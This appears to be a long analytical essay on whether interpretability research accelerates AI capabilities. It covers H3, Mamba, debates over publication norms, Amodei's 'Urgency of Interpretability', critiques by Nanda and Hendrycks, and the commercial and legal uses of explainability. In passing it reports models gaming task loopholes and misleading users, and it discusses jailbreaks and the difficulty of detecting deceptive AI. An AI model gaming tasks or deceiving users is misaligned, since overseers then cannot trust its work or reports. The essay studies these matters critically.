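In December 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues published *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, which introduced a state space architecture called H3. They tested models on two artificial tasks that require lookup. In the first, modelled on induction heads, the model had to recall which token had followed an earlier marker. In the second, associative recall, the model was given a list of keys and values, such as "a 2, c 4, b 3", and then a key whose value it had to supply. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post from September 2023, quotes the H3 team's explanation of how a two-layer attention model could solve the second task. The team said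 Anthropic's construction had inspired this explanation.

Earlier state space models did badly on these tasks, and Fu and colleagues concluded that the models could not remember particular earlier tokens or compare tokens across a text. H3 therefore combines two state space models. The first shifts information forward by a few positions, which lets H3 pair a token with the one before it, much as the earlier of the two attention heads does. H3 multiplies the result by the current input and passes the product to the second model, which stores it over long distances. H3 then multiplies the second model's output by a signal from the current token to pick out what is relevant.

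H3 matched attention on the artificial tasks but fell slightly short on ordinary web text, where its perplexity was within 0.4 points of a transformer's. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A hybrid with 125 million parameters that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point. The researchers scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters and reported that it could generate text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. These were good results for a new architecture, but the models were far smaller than the leading ones of the time.

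Another architecture, Hyena, built on H3. Its developers wrote that the work would not have been possible without research on the mechanisms of transformers, citing Olsson and colleagues among others. Interpretability's influence on both designs is therefore well documented, but it is much less clear how much sooner that influence made better AI available.

### Did the borrowing reach leading models?

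The forum case study argued that H3 and Hyena would probably not shorten the time to advanced AI by much, and that neither was likely to become the state of the art. Its author still took H3 as real evidence for a worry that had seemed mostly theoretical, and came to see publishing good interpretability research as "pretty risky, and extremely valuable".

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Developers had credited interpretability before, but as far as he knew, none of the resulting ideas had contributed to state-of-the-art models or kept their advantage as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that hand-designed structure tends to lose to simple methods with more computing power. Participants in the discussion named some exceptions, including attention itself and skip connections, which carry information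 past a layer. Chan also warned that because so few improvements last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

Mamba, which appeared in December 2023, was a more serious candidate. Albert Gu and Tri Dao designed it so that the current token influences what enters the state, what is read out, and how quickly the state fades. The model can then keep a name and discard filler words. The fixed weighted sum no longer works with this design, so Mamba processes text efficiently with a parallel scan instead.

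Chan took this up himself in March 2024 in *lawrencec's shortform*, a series of brief forum notes. He wrote that Mamba learned as much as modern transformers from a given amount of training computation and needed much less computation to run. It also handled far longer sequences than its training data contained on a toy task based on Anthropic's induction heads. He noted that Mamba's developers had cited mechanistic interpretability as an inspiration because it made them think about what earlier state space models could not do and how to fix it.

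Since then, the design has spread. AI21's Jamba (2024), Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) and IBM's Granite 4.0 (2025) all combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) use a related technique, gated linear attention, in about three-quarters of their layers. But MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used linear attention in earlier models and then returned to full attention for M2 in late 2025. Still, Chan's 2023 claim that nothing of this kind had lasted no longer holds for the architecture.

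The argument that the advance would have happened anyway is stronger for interpretability's contribution. H3 took its name from HiPPO, a method for compressing a sequence into a fixed-size state, which Gu, Dao and colleagues published in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Researchers had been using associative recall to test neural networks' memory since at least 2016. Linear attention also has its own history. Anthropic's paper helped researchers see what state space models lacked, but people building language models from them would probably have soon noticed that the models could not look up earlier information.

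Developing an architecture earlier does not necessarily bring dangerous AI forward by the same amount. Suppose Anthropic's paper made hybrid models available six months early, but developers would otherwise still have had them years before dangerous AI. The paper would then have shortened the timeline only through what developers gained from the head start, such as extra revenue or cheaper experiments. Reducing the compute needed to process long texts may shorten the timeline by days or weeks. H3 and its successors are therefore good evidence that interpretability research can speed up capabilities, but weak evidence that the effect was large.

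### What should decide a release

Concern about H3 in early 2023 had already prompted Chan to discuss publication with Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher. In April, Hobbhahn and Chan argued in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that no single rule fits the whole field, and that the decision to publish should depend on how much the work helps alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) compared with how much it helps capabilities.

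They described three ways in which interpretability could help capabilities. Trying to make a network more interpretable might directly make it more capable, though they knew of no such case. A finding might also motivate a new design. Induction heads had been a core motivation for two recent papers, and the researchers involved had confirmed this. Finally, better tools might speed up developers' experiments, as Olah had also thought.

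They advised sharing the riskiest findings first with a small group of trusted people and publishing the rest widely. They thought foundational discoveries about how networks work carry the most risk, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. They saw less risk in techniques for detecting something in a model, such as probes, and very little in another example of a known kind of circuit. They added that a post on a safety forum reaches a higher proportion of people who care about alignment than a conference paper does, but that it can still go viral, and an idea can't be taken back once it has spread.

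By this standard, the induction-head paper looks risky, because it described a general mechanism in the architecture that everyone used. But it is also the sort of paper that makes interpretability worth doing. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that the risk and the value were linked, because they thought better tools would probably help alignment and capabilities in proportion. If so, the lack of major capability gains so far might mean only that interpretability was not yet good enough to produce them.

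One of the researchers they consulted, who signed as Lucius, made the same point more strongly. He thought that reliably detecting deception might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that was roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expected that anyone who understood models that well could also make far better ones, since developers had found current architectures largely by guesswork.

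If Lucius was right, a record of harmless publications is weak evidence that future ones will be harmless, because the tools that would finally make r large in the break-even test would make m large at about the same time. Hobbhahn and Chan drew a similar lesson from the uneven distribution of impact. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm should not conclude that a major one will be harmless.

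Publication can also weaken safety tests without making any model more capable. Others can scrutinise a published method for detecting deception more easily, but any developer can train against it, which makes it less dependable as an independent check. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommended keeping some evaluations in reserve.

The people they consulted disagreed widely. Neel Nanda, a coauthor of the induction-head paper, wanted a large, open field and opposed secrecy, though he thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities. He worried more about which research people chose to do, and would be unhappy if the field came to reward making models better. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, pointed out that many methods that make networks more interpretable also make them perform worse. He added that research too risky to publish is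 often not worth doing, and that those who do it should have no stake in the profits, which would rule out employees with shares in an AI company. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favoured a large community that shared its findings only among its members and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

### The objection about Anthropic

One commenter thought this caution was excessive. The commenter argued that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so publishing was an easy way to improve the relative pace of safety research. The commenter also thought that researchers who had decided not to work specifically on advancing capabilities could probably ignore the side effects of their work.

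Another participant objected that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no such decision. This participant said that the company as a whole clearly meant to advance capabilities, even if it did so for the sake of safety research or its competitive position. Someone replied that the interpretability team was not working on capabilities, whatever the rest of the company did. The objector answered that an organisation's incentives usually predict a team's behaviour better than the team's stated goals do, and guessed that the team was under substantial pressure to produce insights that would help colleagues build better models.

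The two sides of this exchange meant different things by "pressure". A sceptic doubted that managers were setting research priorities according to their value for capabilities, and thought the team probably chose its own directions. The objector meant something subtler, that people want to do work that excites those around them, and at an AI company much of that excitement is about more useful models. Neither offered evidence from inside Anthropic. The objector's weaker claim is quite plausible, and the pressure it describes resembles the demand for practical results that Olah had met in his interviews before joining the company.

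The objection undermines the idea that interpretability researchers' good intentions settle the question, because the same company employs people who can apply their results. It also matters for the review Olah described, because Anthropic itself weighs the safety benefits against the capabilities risks. It does not show that the induction-head paper was a mistake.

The imbalance between the two fields can also be a reason to publish less. If interpretability research is scarce and capabilities researchers are plentiful, a new paper may be especially valuable to the few safety researchers who need it, but many more of its readers will be looking for ways to improve models. For this reason, James Payor, another participant, thought researchers were publishing too much. He cited Anthropic's work on transformer circuits as an example and proposed that researchers share their insights with groups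 they trusted.

### How much could publication matter?

One commenter estimated that publication norms of this kind could make a difference "on the order of 10%" to the speed of capabilities progress. The commenter added that this could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how dangerous one considers AI. The commenter didn't explain how they reached these figures, but few others in this debate have tried to quantify the trade-off.

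The figures translate roughly into the terms of the break-even test. If dangerous AI would otherwise be ten years away, 10% faster progress shortens that to about 9.1 years, a loss of about 11 months. If the commenter meant percentage points, a change of 0.1 to 1 points over those 11 months implies that each lost month adds about 0.01 to 0.09 points of risk. The 10% is an estimate for a set of norms, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to a single paper or even to Anthropic's whole output.

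The opponent of the proposed restrictions accepted that publication norms could substantially affect capabilities, but replied that they could also substantially affect interpretability and that the restrictions would do more harm than good. This is a disagreement about r, which an estimate of acceleration cannot settle.

The forum writer 1a3orn, quoted by another participant, gave a reason to think r might be large. Interpretability could improve mainly through software that thousands of people use and gradually refine, as other programming tools have, and secrecy would prevent this. 1a3orn thought such open development would probably speed up capabilities, but preferred a world in which capabilities were six months further ahead after five years and everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. On the previous figures, those six months would add about 0.05 to 0.5 points of risk.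 Widespread inspection could offset that, provided the tools really revealed the dangerous tendencies. Payor replied that people can build a system they do not understand out of parts that they do.

Some spillover would not show up in citations. One participant argued that Olah's articles were common reading in machine learning courses, and that anyone trying to build AGI as fast as possible would want to hire him. A sceptic thought the articles were popular because they were interesting and well presented, and offered an even bet that if good engineers were surveyed for a top-ten reading list, none of Olah's interpretability work would make it. The first participant wanted odds of two to one, and nobody reported running the survey.

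### Had capabilities gained more than alignment?

One commenter on the H3 case study made a sharper criticism, judging the whole field "net-bad" so far. Defenders often pointed out that interpretability had produced almost no lasting gains in capabilities, and the commenter thought the same was true of alignment. The commenter also thought that papers using interpretability for capabilities were better and far more numerous than those using it for alignment. The only new alignment method the commenter knew to have come from the field was activation addition, a form of steering in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's activations.

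The commenter blamed the difference on how researchers chose their questions. Anthropic set out to understand transformers in general, while the group behind activation addition wanted to understand models' values. If capabilities are easier to improve than alignment, general knowledge will mostly benefit capabilities. The commenter therefore recommended studying models' values directly, and expected a general solution to superposition to do more harm than good unless AGI was close.

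Others replied that the list of alignment methods was too short. Inference-time intervention, a similar steering technique, had reportedly grown out of interpretability work on a model that played the board game Othello. Attempts to edit the facts stored in a model arguably belonged on the list too. Some also questioned the standard of comparison, since researchers seeking a full understanding of models did not expect to produce finished alignment methods along the way.

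One participant argued that even if capabilities are easier to improve, it doesn't follow that each new insight helps them more. If there are many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more may add very little, while if alignment is hard, a single workable approach could be extremely valuable. This seems right, and it weakens the argument from numbers of papers, because ten modest architecture papers might change less than one reliable test for deception. But no such test existed in 2023, so the argument supports interpretability's potential more than its results up to then.

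In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University answers people who doubt that interpretability is useful at all. He argues that sustained study of attention across the field has led to many fundamental improvements. His examples include "attention sinks", tokens that receive a lot of attention even when they carry little meaning, and outlier values, a few internal numbers far larger than the rest. Much of this analysis was informal and mixed with trial and error, but Potts thinks it still counts as interpretability.

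His examples make the field look more useful and its spillover larger. How much of either should be attributed to Anthropic depends on how interpretability is defined. If it includes any engineer's attempt to find out why attention behaves strangely, it has clearly improved capabilities, but much of that work would have happened without a safety argument or any Anthropic paper. If it means the systematic recovery of circuits, H3 remains the clearer example.

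Potts wants researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analyzing models to improving them. The main reason Olah's 2019 bet looked safe was that other ways of improving models worked so much better than interpretability. If researchers find the methods Potts wants, that will no longer be true.

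## Amodei's 2025 essay and its argument from urgency

In 2019, Olah had to explain why interpretability was worth pursuing even though it would probably speed up AI. In "The Urgency of Interpretability", published in April 2025, Amodei worried instead that interpretability would come too late because AI was advancing so fast.

### From opacity to urgency

Amodei begins by saying that ten years in the field have taught him that AI progress is "driven by forces too powerful to stop", but that people can influence the order in which they build things and how they use them. He compares AI to a bus that people can steer but cannot stop. One way to steer it would be to understand models before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

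Amodei then argues that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. Developers cannot predict the mechanisms that training produces, so they struggle to rule out harmful behaviour. Ordinary testing is especially weak against deception. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer might be informative but nobody should rely on it.

Opacity also makes it hard to agree on how large the danger is. Experiments had shown models lying after somewhat artificial training, and models in ordinary use sometimes did something like cheating on a test. But Amodei knew of no solid evidence that a model had developed a general intention to deceive people to gain power. Without a way to detect such an intention in a model, people had only theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions.

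Some readers thought Amodei was understating the evidence. In an online discussion among people who follow AI safety, one commenter pointed to recent Anthropic and OpenAI models that exploited loopholes in their tasks and misled users about it. This is a fair objection to his statement that there was no solid real-world evidence of deception, but a weaker objection to his narrower claim about deception in pursuit of power.

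Amodei also applies the argument to misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around these defences. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. That would require a much more complete picture of the model than detecting one deceptive plan would.

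Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems. Developers would scan a model, try to fix the problems they found with ordinary training methods, and scan it again, though he warns in a footnote against training directly on the scan's results. He admits that a gap remains between the science and its practical use. His main evidence that researchers can close it is an exercise in which colleagues planted a flaw in a model and several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He would "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years.

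But Amodei thinks that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He therefore concludes that interpretability has to move faster.

Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035. Even if powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027 and the MRI in April 2030, the gap is more than two years. The dates are loose, since "within" allows for an earlier MRI and "as soon as" for later AI. But if they are taken at face value, the tool will probably not be ready in time for the systems he most wants to scan.

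Anthropic's own target is earlier, and Amodei states it as getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He does not define "reliably" or say which problems count, so Anthropic could meet the target with a tool that finds many ordinary faults but misses a rare, well-hidden one. He also does not explain why Anthropic should get there so much sooner than his bet on the field implies. The most likely explanation is that detecting "most model problems" is easier than building a scan that works on very advanced AI.

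### What he wants people to do

The most direct of Amodei's three proposals is more interpretability research. He says Anthropic is "doubling down" on it and investing in start-ups that work on it. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to commit more resources too, partly by warning them that Anthropic intends to turn the research into a commercial advantage. He also invites academics to take part, since much of the work doesn't need huge amounts of computing power, and neuroscientists, since it is far easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains.

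Amodei wants governments to require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. He opposes making interpretability tests compulsory for now, because the methods are too undeveloped for legislators to know what to require.

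His remaining proposal is export controls on advanced chips to China. If the United States and its allies have a clear lead as they approach very powerful AI, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before going further. He thinks well-enforced controls could produce a lead of one or two years, and that even this might decide whether a working "MRI for AI" exists in time. He points out that in the year before the essay, researchers had gone from being unable to trace a model's reasoning to doing so in some cases.

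### The missing question

Amodei doesn't discuss in the essay whether interpretability research speeds up capabilities. He writes that all three of his proposals, including "accelerating interpretability", have "few meaningful downsides". He doesn't support this by comparing the safety benefits with any spillover into capabilities, so the phrase can't be read as a judgment that the spillover is small. At least one person involved probably knew of the question, since Amodei thanks Olah for comments on drafts.

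Amodei could have raised the risk of advancing capabilities when he described the scan. Besides deception and power-seeking, he wants it to reveal the "cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole". An auditor would use this information to judge what a model might be capable of, but a developer could also use it to decide what to train next. The cycle of scanning, treating and rescanning a model works for weaknesses in reasoning just as it does for dishonesty.

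Amodei could also have raised the question of whether interpretability advances capabilities where he describes fields that are closed to AI, since opening them would bring in money for building stronger models. The question also applies to his call for far more researchers, because a larger field would produce more of the general discoveries that architecture designers can use, as the H3 team did.

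In the online discussion of Amodei's essay, one participant recalled earlier predictions that interpretability would be useful for capabilities. This participant had doubted that it would get far enough to compete with more direct capabilities research, but thought Anthropic's plan to profit from it might be a reason to reconsider. Another complained that Amodei welcomed interpretability as a capabilities advantage and still presented it as safety work, as if the two did not conflict in a race.

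A software engineer from outside the field went further a little later, arguing that mechanistic interpretability would speed up capabilities more than safety. He expected that a mature science of neural networks would suggest better algorithms and that more reliable products would attract more investment. Several researchers had told him that the algorithmic gains would not work the way he imagined, and he was unsure whether they were right or the field was just too young. A year later he viewed the research more favourably, because the models of mid-2026 seemed so powerful to him that anything that might detect scheming seemed urgent, but he did not withdraw his claim about acceleration.

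### Does a small push matter?

The best defence of the omission is the essay's first premise. If enormous economic and political forces are driving AI forward, a few insights from interpretability will hardly change its speed. Companies already have thousands of engineers looking for improvements, and if one idea is missing they will find another. In the break-even test, this means m is close to zero. H3 fits this reasonably well, since its design was based partly on Anthropic's research but it probably had little effect on when powerful AI arrives.

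Amodei's picture of a race suggests a further argument. If extra research brings a working MRI forward by twelve months and powerful AI forward by one, interpretability still gains eleven months on AI. Research aimed at interpretability will usually help interpretability more than anything else, so the race is a good reason to do more of it. But legislators and people working on other safety methods would also have one month less to prepare, and they may get nothing in return.

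The weak point of the defence is that AI progress may be easy to speed up even if nobody can stop it. Readers also questioned whether progress is unstoppable. One called the claim propaganda, saying that Amodei had asserted it without argument and that it was very convenient for someone who runs an AI company. Another replied that Amodei might sincerely believe it, that many people had argued for it elsewhere, and that an author need not repeat every argument. The critic accepted the last point but said that Anthropic had rarely explained in public why it was ethical to speed up a technology it considered so dangerous. The claim's convenience is a good reason to want a written argument for it, though it doesn't make the claim false.

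The premise also complicates the plan to buy time. Export controls could slow China down, but the leading companies would then have to slow themselves down to use the lead. In a footnote, Amodei says he is quite sceptical that even companies in democratic countries could do this, and compares it to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence.

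This argument is nearly circular, because researchers need time to make interpretability reliable, companies will give them time only if they see compelling evidence, and that evidence is most likely to come from interpretability. But catching one model in one dangerous plan is much easier than building a scan that finds most problems in any model, so an early catch could persuade companies to allow time for the rest of the work. The plan still depends on a dangerous model turning up early enough, on researchers catching it, and on rivals believing them. One reader nonetheless welcomed the proposal as a version of an older idea, a short slowdown at the right moment, and the proposal is probably the most useful part of the essay for anyone who wants more time.

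If an extra year or two would help so much, losing even a month does some harm. If, for example, a two-year lead raised the chance of having a working MRI in time from 30% to 60%, and having one lowered the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, the lead would reduce the risk by 0.6 points, or 0.025 points per month. At that rate, research that removed 0.5 points of risk would still be net positive if it brought powerful AI forward by almost 20 months. Research that removed only 0.02 points, because its tools were weak or arrived late, would be net negative if it brought powerful AI forward by even one month.

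The defence therefore works if interpretability produces large safety benefits in time. That is exactly what the essay's best-known critics doubted.

### Can it reliably detect deception?

Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) argued that current lines of research, in interpretability or any other method, will not produce a highly reliable way to check whether a superintelligent system is safe. Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to such a check. He first presented the post as an answer to that belief, then corrected himself when he saw that Amodei had not explicitly made so strong a claim.

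The usual case for interpretability is that a model can fake its answers much more easily than its internal processes. Nanda thinks people who make this case judge the flaws of behavioural tests more harshly than those of interpretability. Sparse autoencoders leave reconstruction errors and miss features, and researchers have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. A model also contains a long tail of messy special-purpose rules alongside its cleaner mechanisms, and a capable one might learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools cannot decipher them.

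The hardest problem is proving a negative, since a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have overlooked it. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. One reader suggested that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid this problem by running only that part. Another replied that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it covered. Nanda added that a superintelligent system might hide something harmful in a part that people believed they understood.

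Others defended a special role for interpretability. One reader argued, much as *Core Views* does, that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that passes them all. Another argued that because companies train their models heavily to sound friendly, what a commercial model says may be a worse guide to its aims than what happens inside it. Both points are sound reasons to think behavioural tests can fail, but neither shows that interpretability will work when they do.

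Nanda still recommended interpretability, as one layer in a portfolio of imperfect defences. For instance, probes that need little compute could monitor a model in use and trigger a more compute-intensive check when they detect something suspicious. Even a tool that misses a lot is useful if it misses different things from the other layers. His rough standard for high reliability was a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a tool that "can reliably detect most model problems" could fall far short of that. He and Amodei might therefore agree about much of what is achievable by 2027, but they disagree about how much confidence it would justify in a very advanced system. If Nanda is right, r is smaller than the comparison with an MRI suggests.

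### Is the whole programme a mistake?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject mechanistic interpretability as a research programme. They compare AI models to the weather and to living things, which scientists rarely study by tracing every particle. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, and they argue that any explanation short enough for people to use must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

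Hendrycks and Hiscott list methods that had disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different set of texts. A months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model found components involved in one task, but those components worked less well when the format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

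That is too harsh. Saliency maps are not designed to recover a model's algorithms, so their failure is weak evidence about circuits. The list also omits Anthropic's circuit results from earlier that year, such as the Dallas experiment. But the two critics had a much stronger case on practical safety gains, because those results explain how a model answers a question and do not catch a dangerous model.

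They prefer "representation engineering", a top-down approach to reading and changing patterns spread across many neurons, which Hendrycks has promoted for some time. They argue that it has already made models more honest and harder to attack. They point out that a real MRI shows blood flow in regions of the brain but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so Amodei's comparison fits their approach better than his.

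Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a short explanation really captured what a model does, the model itself could probably be far simpler and "orders of magnitude more efficient". They use this argument to question whether such explanations exist, and do not discuss spillover into capabilities. But if such explanations do exist, the argument gives reason to expect that complete success at interpretability would also make AI much cheaper to run, which is close to what some researchers had feared in 2023.

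Christopher Potts answered sceptics of this kind in August 2025, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand, because people designed the networks and can examine every part of them. He credits interpretability with many improvements to models but concedes that he cannot point to a safety success. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, without any publicly known help from the study of circuits.

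This defence is awkward for Amodei to use because it supports the usefulness of interpretability mainly by pointing to capabilities. By Potts's account, in the summer of 2025 the field had clear examples of spillover into capabilities but none of the safety benefit that was supposed to outweigh it. Potts was still optimistic about the long run. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on massive behavioural testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, for when behavioural tests stop working.

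Nanda moved further from the original ambition. Wiblin, who interviewed him that summer for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now considered the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a big convert to probes, a simple technique that he found boring but effective. In his December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he described how his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models in favour of work that it could test on current models against concrete safety goals. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 overview, *The Story So Far*, describes a similar change across the field, followed by renewed excitement.

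The change affects how much interpretability research advances capabilities, as well as how much it improves safety. Hobbhahn and Chan had worried much more about capabilities gains from foundational discoveries than from tools such as probes. If the field builds detectors and stops looking for a full explanation of how models work, it should produce fewer ideas that model designers can use. Amodei's essay asks for more of both kinds of research and does not distinguish between them.

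## Interpretability as a commercial advantage, 2025 to 2026

Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability for a business reason as well as a safety one. He wrote that Anthropic would try to apply the research commercially to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. Competitors who disliked the idea, he argued, should invest more in interpretability themselves.

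### How competition is supposed to help

Suppose a bank chooses Claude over OpenAI's models because Anthropic can explain its model's decisions and OpenAI cannot. To win the next contract, OpenAI would hire interpretability researchers, who could also look for deception in its models. Competition would then lead more of the industry to work on safety without moral persuasion. Anthropic defended RLHF in a similar way in 2023.

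A rival will follow if the business at stake is worth more than the research costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers who care about explanations spend $2 billion a year on AI, and that a rival could win a quarter of this by offering explanations and keep 40 cents of each dollar after running costs. Offering explanations would then earn the rival $200 million a year, enough for a large research team. If those customers spent only $50 million a year, it would earn $5 million, enough for a handful of people. The argument therefore depends on a fairly big market for explanations.

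Amodei's two aims conflict, because the safety benefit he describes requires rivals to catch up, which would end Anthropic's unique advantage. But the conflict is mild, since Anthropic can publish a method while still controlling access to Claude's parameters. A month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released software for tracing circuits in open models. Anyone can use the software on a model whose parameters are public, and OpenAI can apply the same ideas to its own models, but a bank that wants to look inside Claude still needs Anthropic's cooperation.

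Finally, the argument depends on rivals copying the part of the research that helps with safety. A bank wants understandable reasons for ordinary decisions. A company could satisfy it with software that writes convincing explanations, and never build the tools an auditor needs to find a rare tendency that the model may be hiding. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument, since customers have no particular reason to pay for tools that are harder to build.

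### Who is buying Claude?

Anthropic's customers mostly pay for the work Claude does, rather than for interpretability. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year. Programmers can run the code Claude writes to see whether it works, so they have limited interest in how Claude arrived at it.

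Revenue is also concentrated, with five customers supplying a quarter of it in the first nine months of the year, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the company's prospectus. A rival studying these figures would conclude that it should build a better coding model.

But the figures are a poor test of Amodei's claim, which is about customers who stay away. If a hospital or an insurer won't use a model because it can't see how the model works, the money it would have spent doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. The better test is whether interpretability would remove that obstacle. Amodei's most specific example is mortgage lending, where he calls the inability to see inside a model "literally a legal blocker".

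### What a lender has to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons the lender actually relied on. The lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It may not say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

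The duty is limited. The official commentary on Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the lender can simply give "length of employment" as a reason. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender that uses a traditional scorecard can calculate its reasons for refusing an applicant. One method allowed under the commentary is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 90 points for payment history, 70 for existing debt and 35 for length of employment, and a refused applicant got 40, 55 and 30. The shortfalls are 50, 15 and 5, so payment history is the first reason and existing debt the second. A language model that has read a whole application has no such table of points, which is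 the difficulty in Amodei's example.

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must design such systems so that the businesses using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Once the relevant rules apply, a person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the business for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, though the Act does not require a map of the model's circuits.

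Businesses may also be able to comply with Europe's data protection law without looking inside their automated systems. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving her a complicated formula would not explain the decision. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A business can often work that out by changing the inputs and running the system again.

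Amodei's "legal blocker" is therefore real but smaller than his wording suggests. The law stops a lender from using a model if the lender can't state the reasons for the model's decisions, but it doesn't require those reasons to come from the model's internals. A lender could, for instance, have Claude do most of the paperwork by extracting income and debts from an applicant's documents, then use a scorecard to make the decision and supply the reasons.

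### What the tools can supply

A model asked why it refused an applicant could give a sensible explanation that had nothing to do with the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of its computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it had done it, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

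Attribution graphs, like the one for the Dallas question, are meant to show what actually happened inside the model, but they gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. If they worked as well on loan applications, a lender that refused 1,000 people could satisfactorily explain about 250 of the refusals. Analyzing all 1,000 at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Mortgage files would probably take longer, since they are far longer than the prompts that took Anthropic's researchers a few hours each.

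These figures come from early 2025, and researchers have since automated part of the labelling. The law also requires only the principal reasons for a refusal, so a lender could do without the full mechanism. But a lender owes those reasons to every refused applicant, so it cannot rely on a method that fails in most cases. The method would have to become far more reliable to compete with a scorecard.

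Interpretability looks more promising for checking how a model treats groups of people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked language models to screen job candidates. Prompts warning against discrimination had worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by race or gender by up to 12%. They then found and neutralised the directions in the models' activations that corresponded to race and gender, which usually reduced the differences to below 1%.

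Lenders could use this, since American law also forbids discrimination in credit. However, it repairs the model without giving individual applicants a reason for the lender's decision. It is also closer to steering than to the complete understanding that Amodei's scan would need.

Science may be a better market than lending. Amodei notes that AI has become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that people often can't understand the patterns behind the predictions. He cites recent papers in which interpretability helped. Scientific customers want the explanation itself, though no law requires it, and laboratory experiments can expose a wrong pattern. This use is close to "microscope AI", which Olah in 2019 thought the least likely of his four benefits. A drug company might pay well for it, but a tool that finds biological patterns in a DNA model won't necessarily be good at finding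 deception in Claude.

### What Anthropic has sold and financed

Claude's safety filters are a clearer case of interpretability with commercial value. Anthropic uses AI models called classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons. Running a second model on every exchange is expensive, and blocking harmless requests annoys customers.

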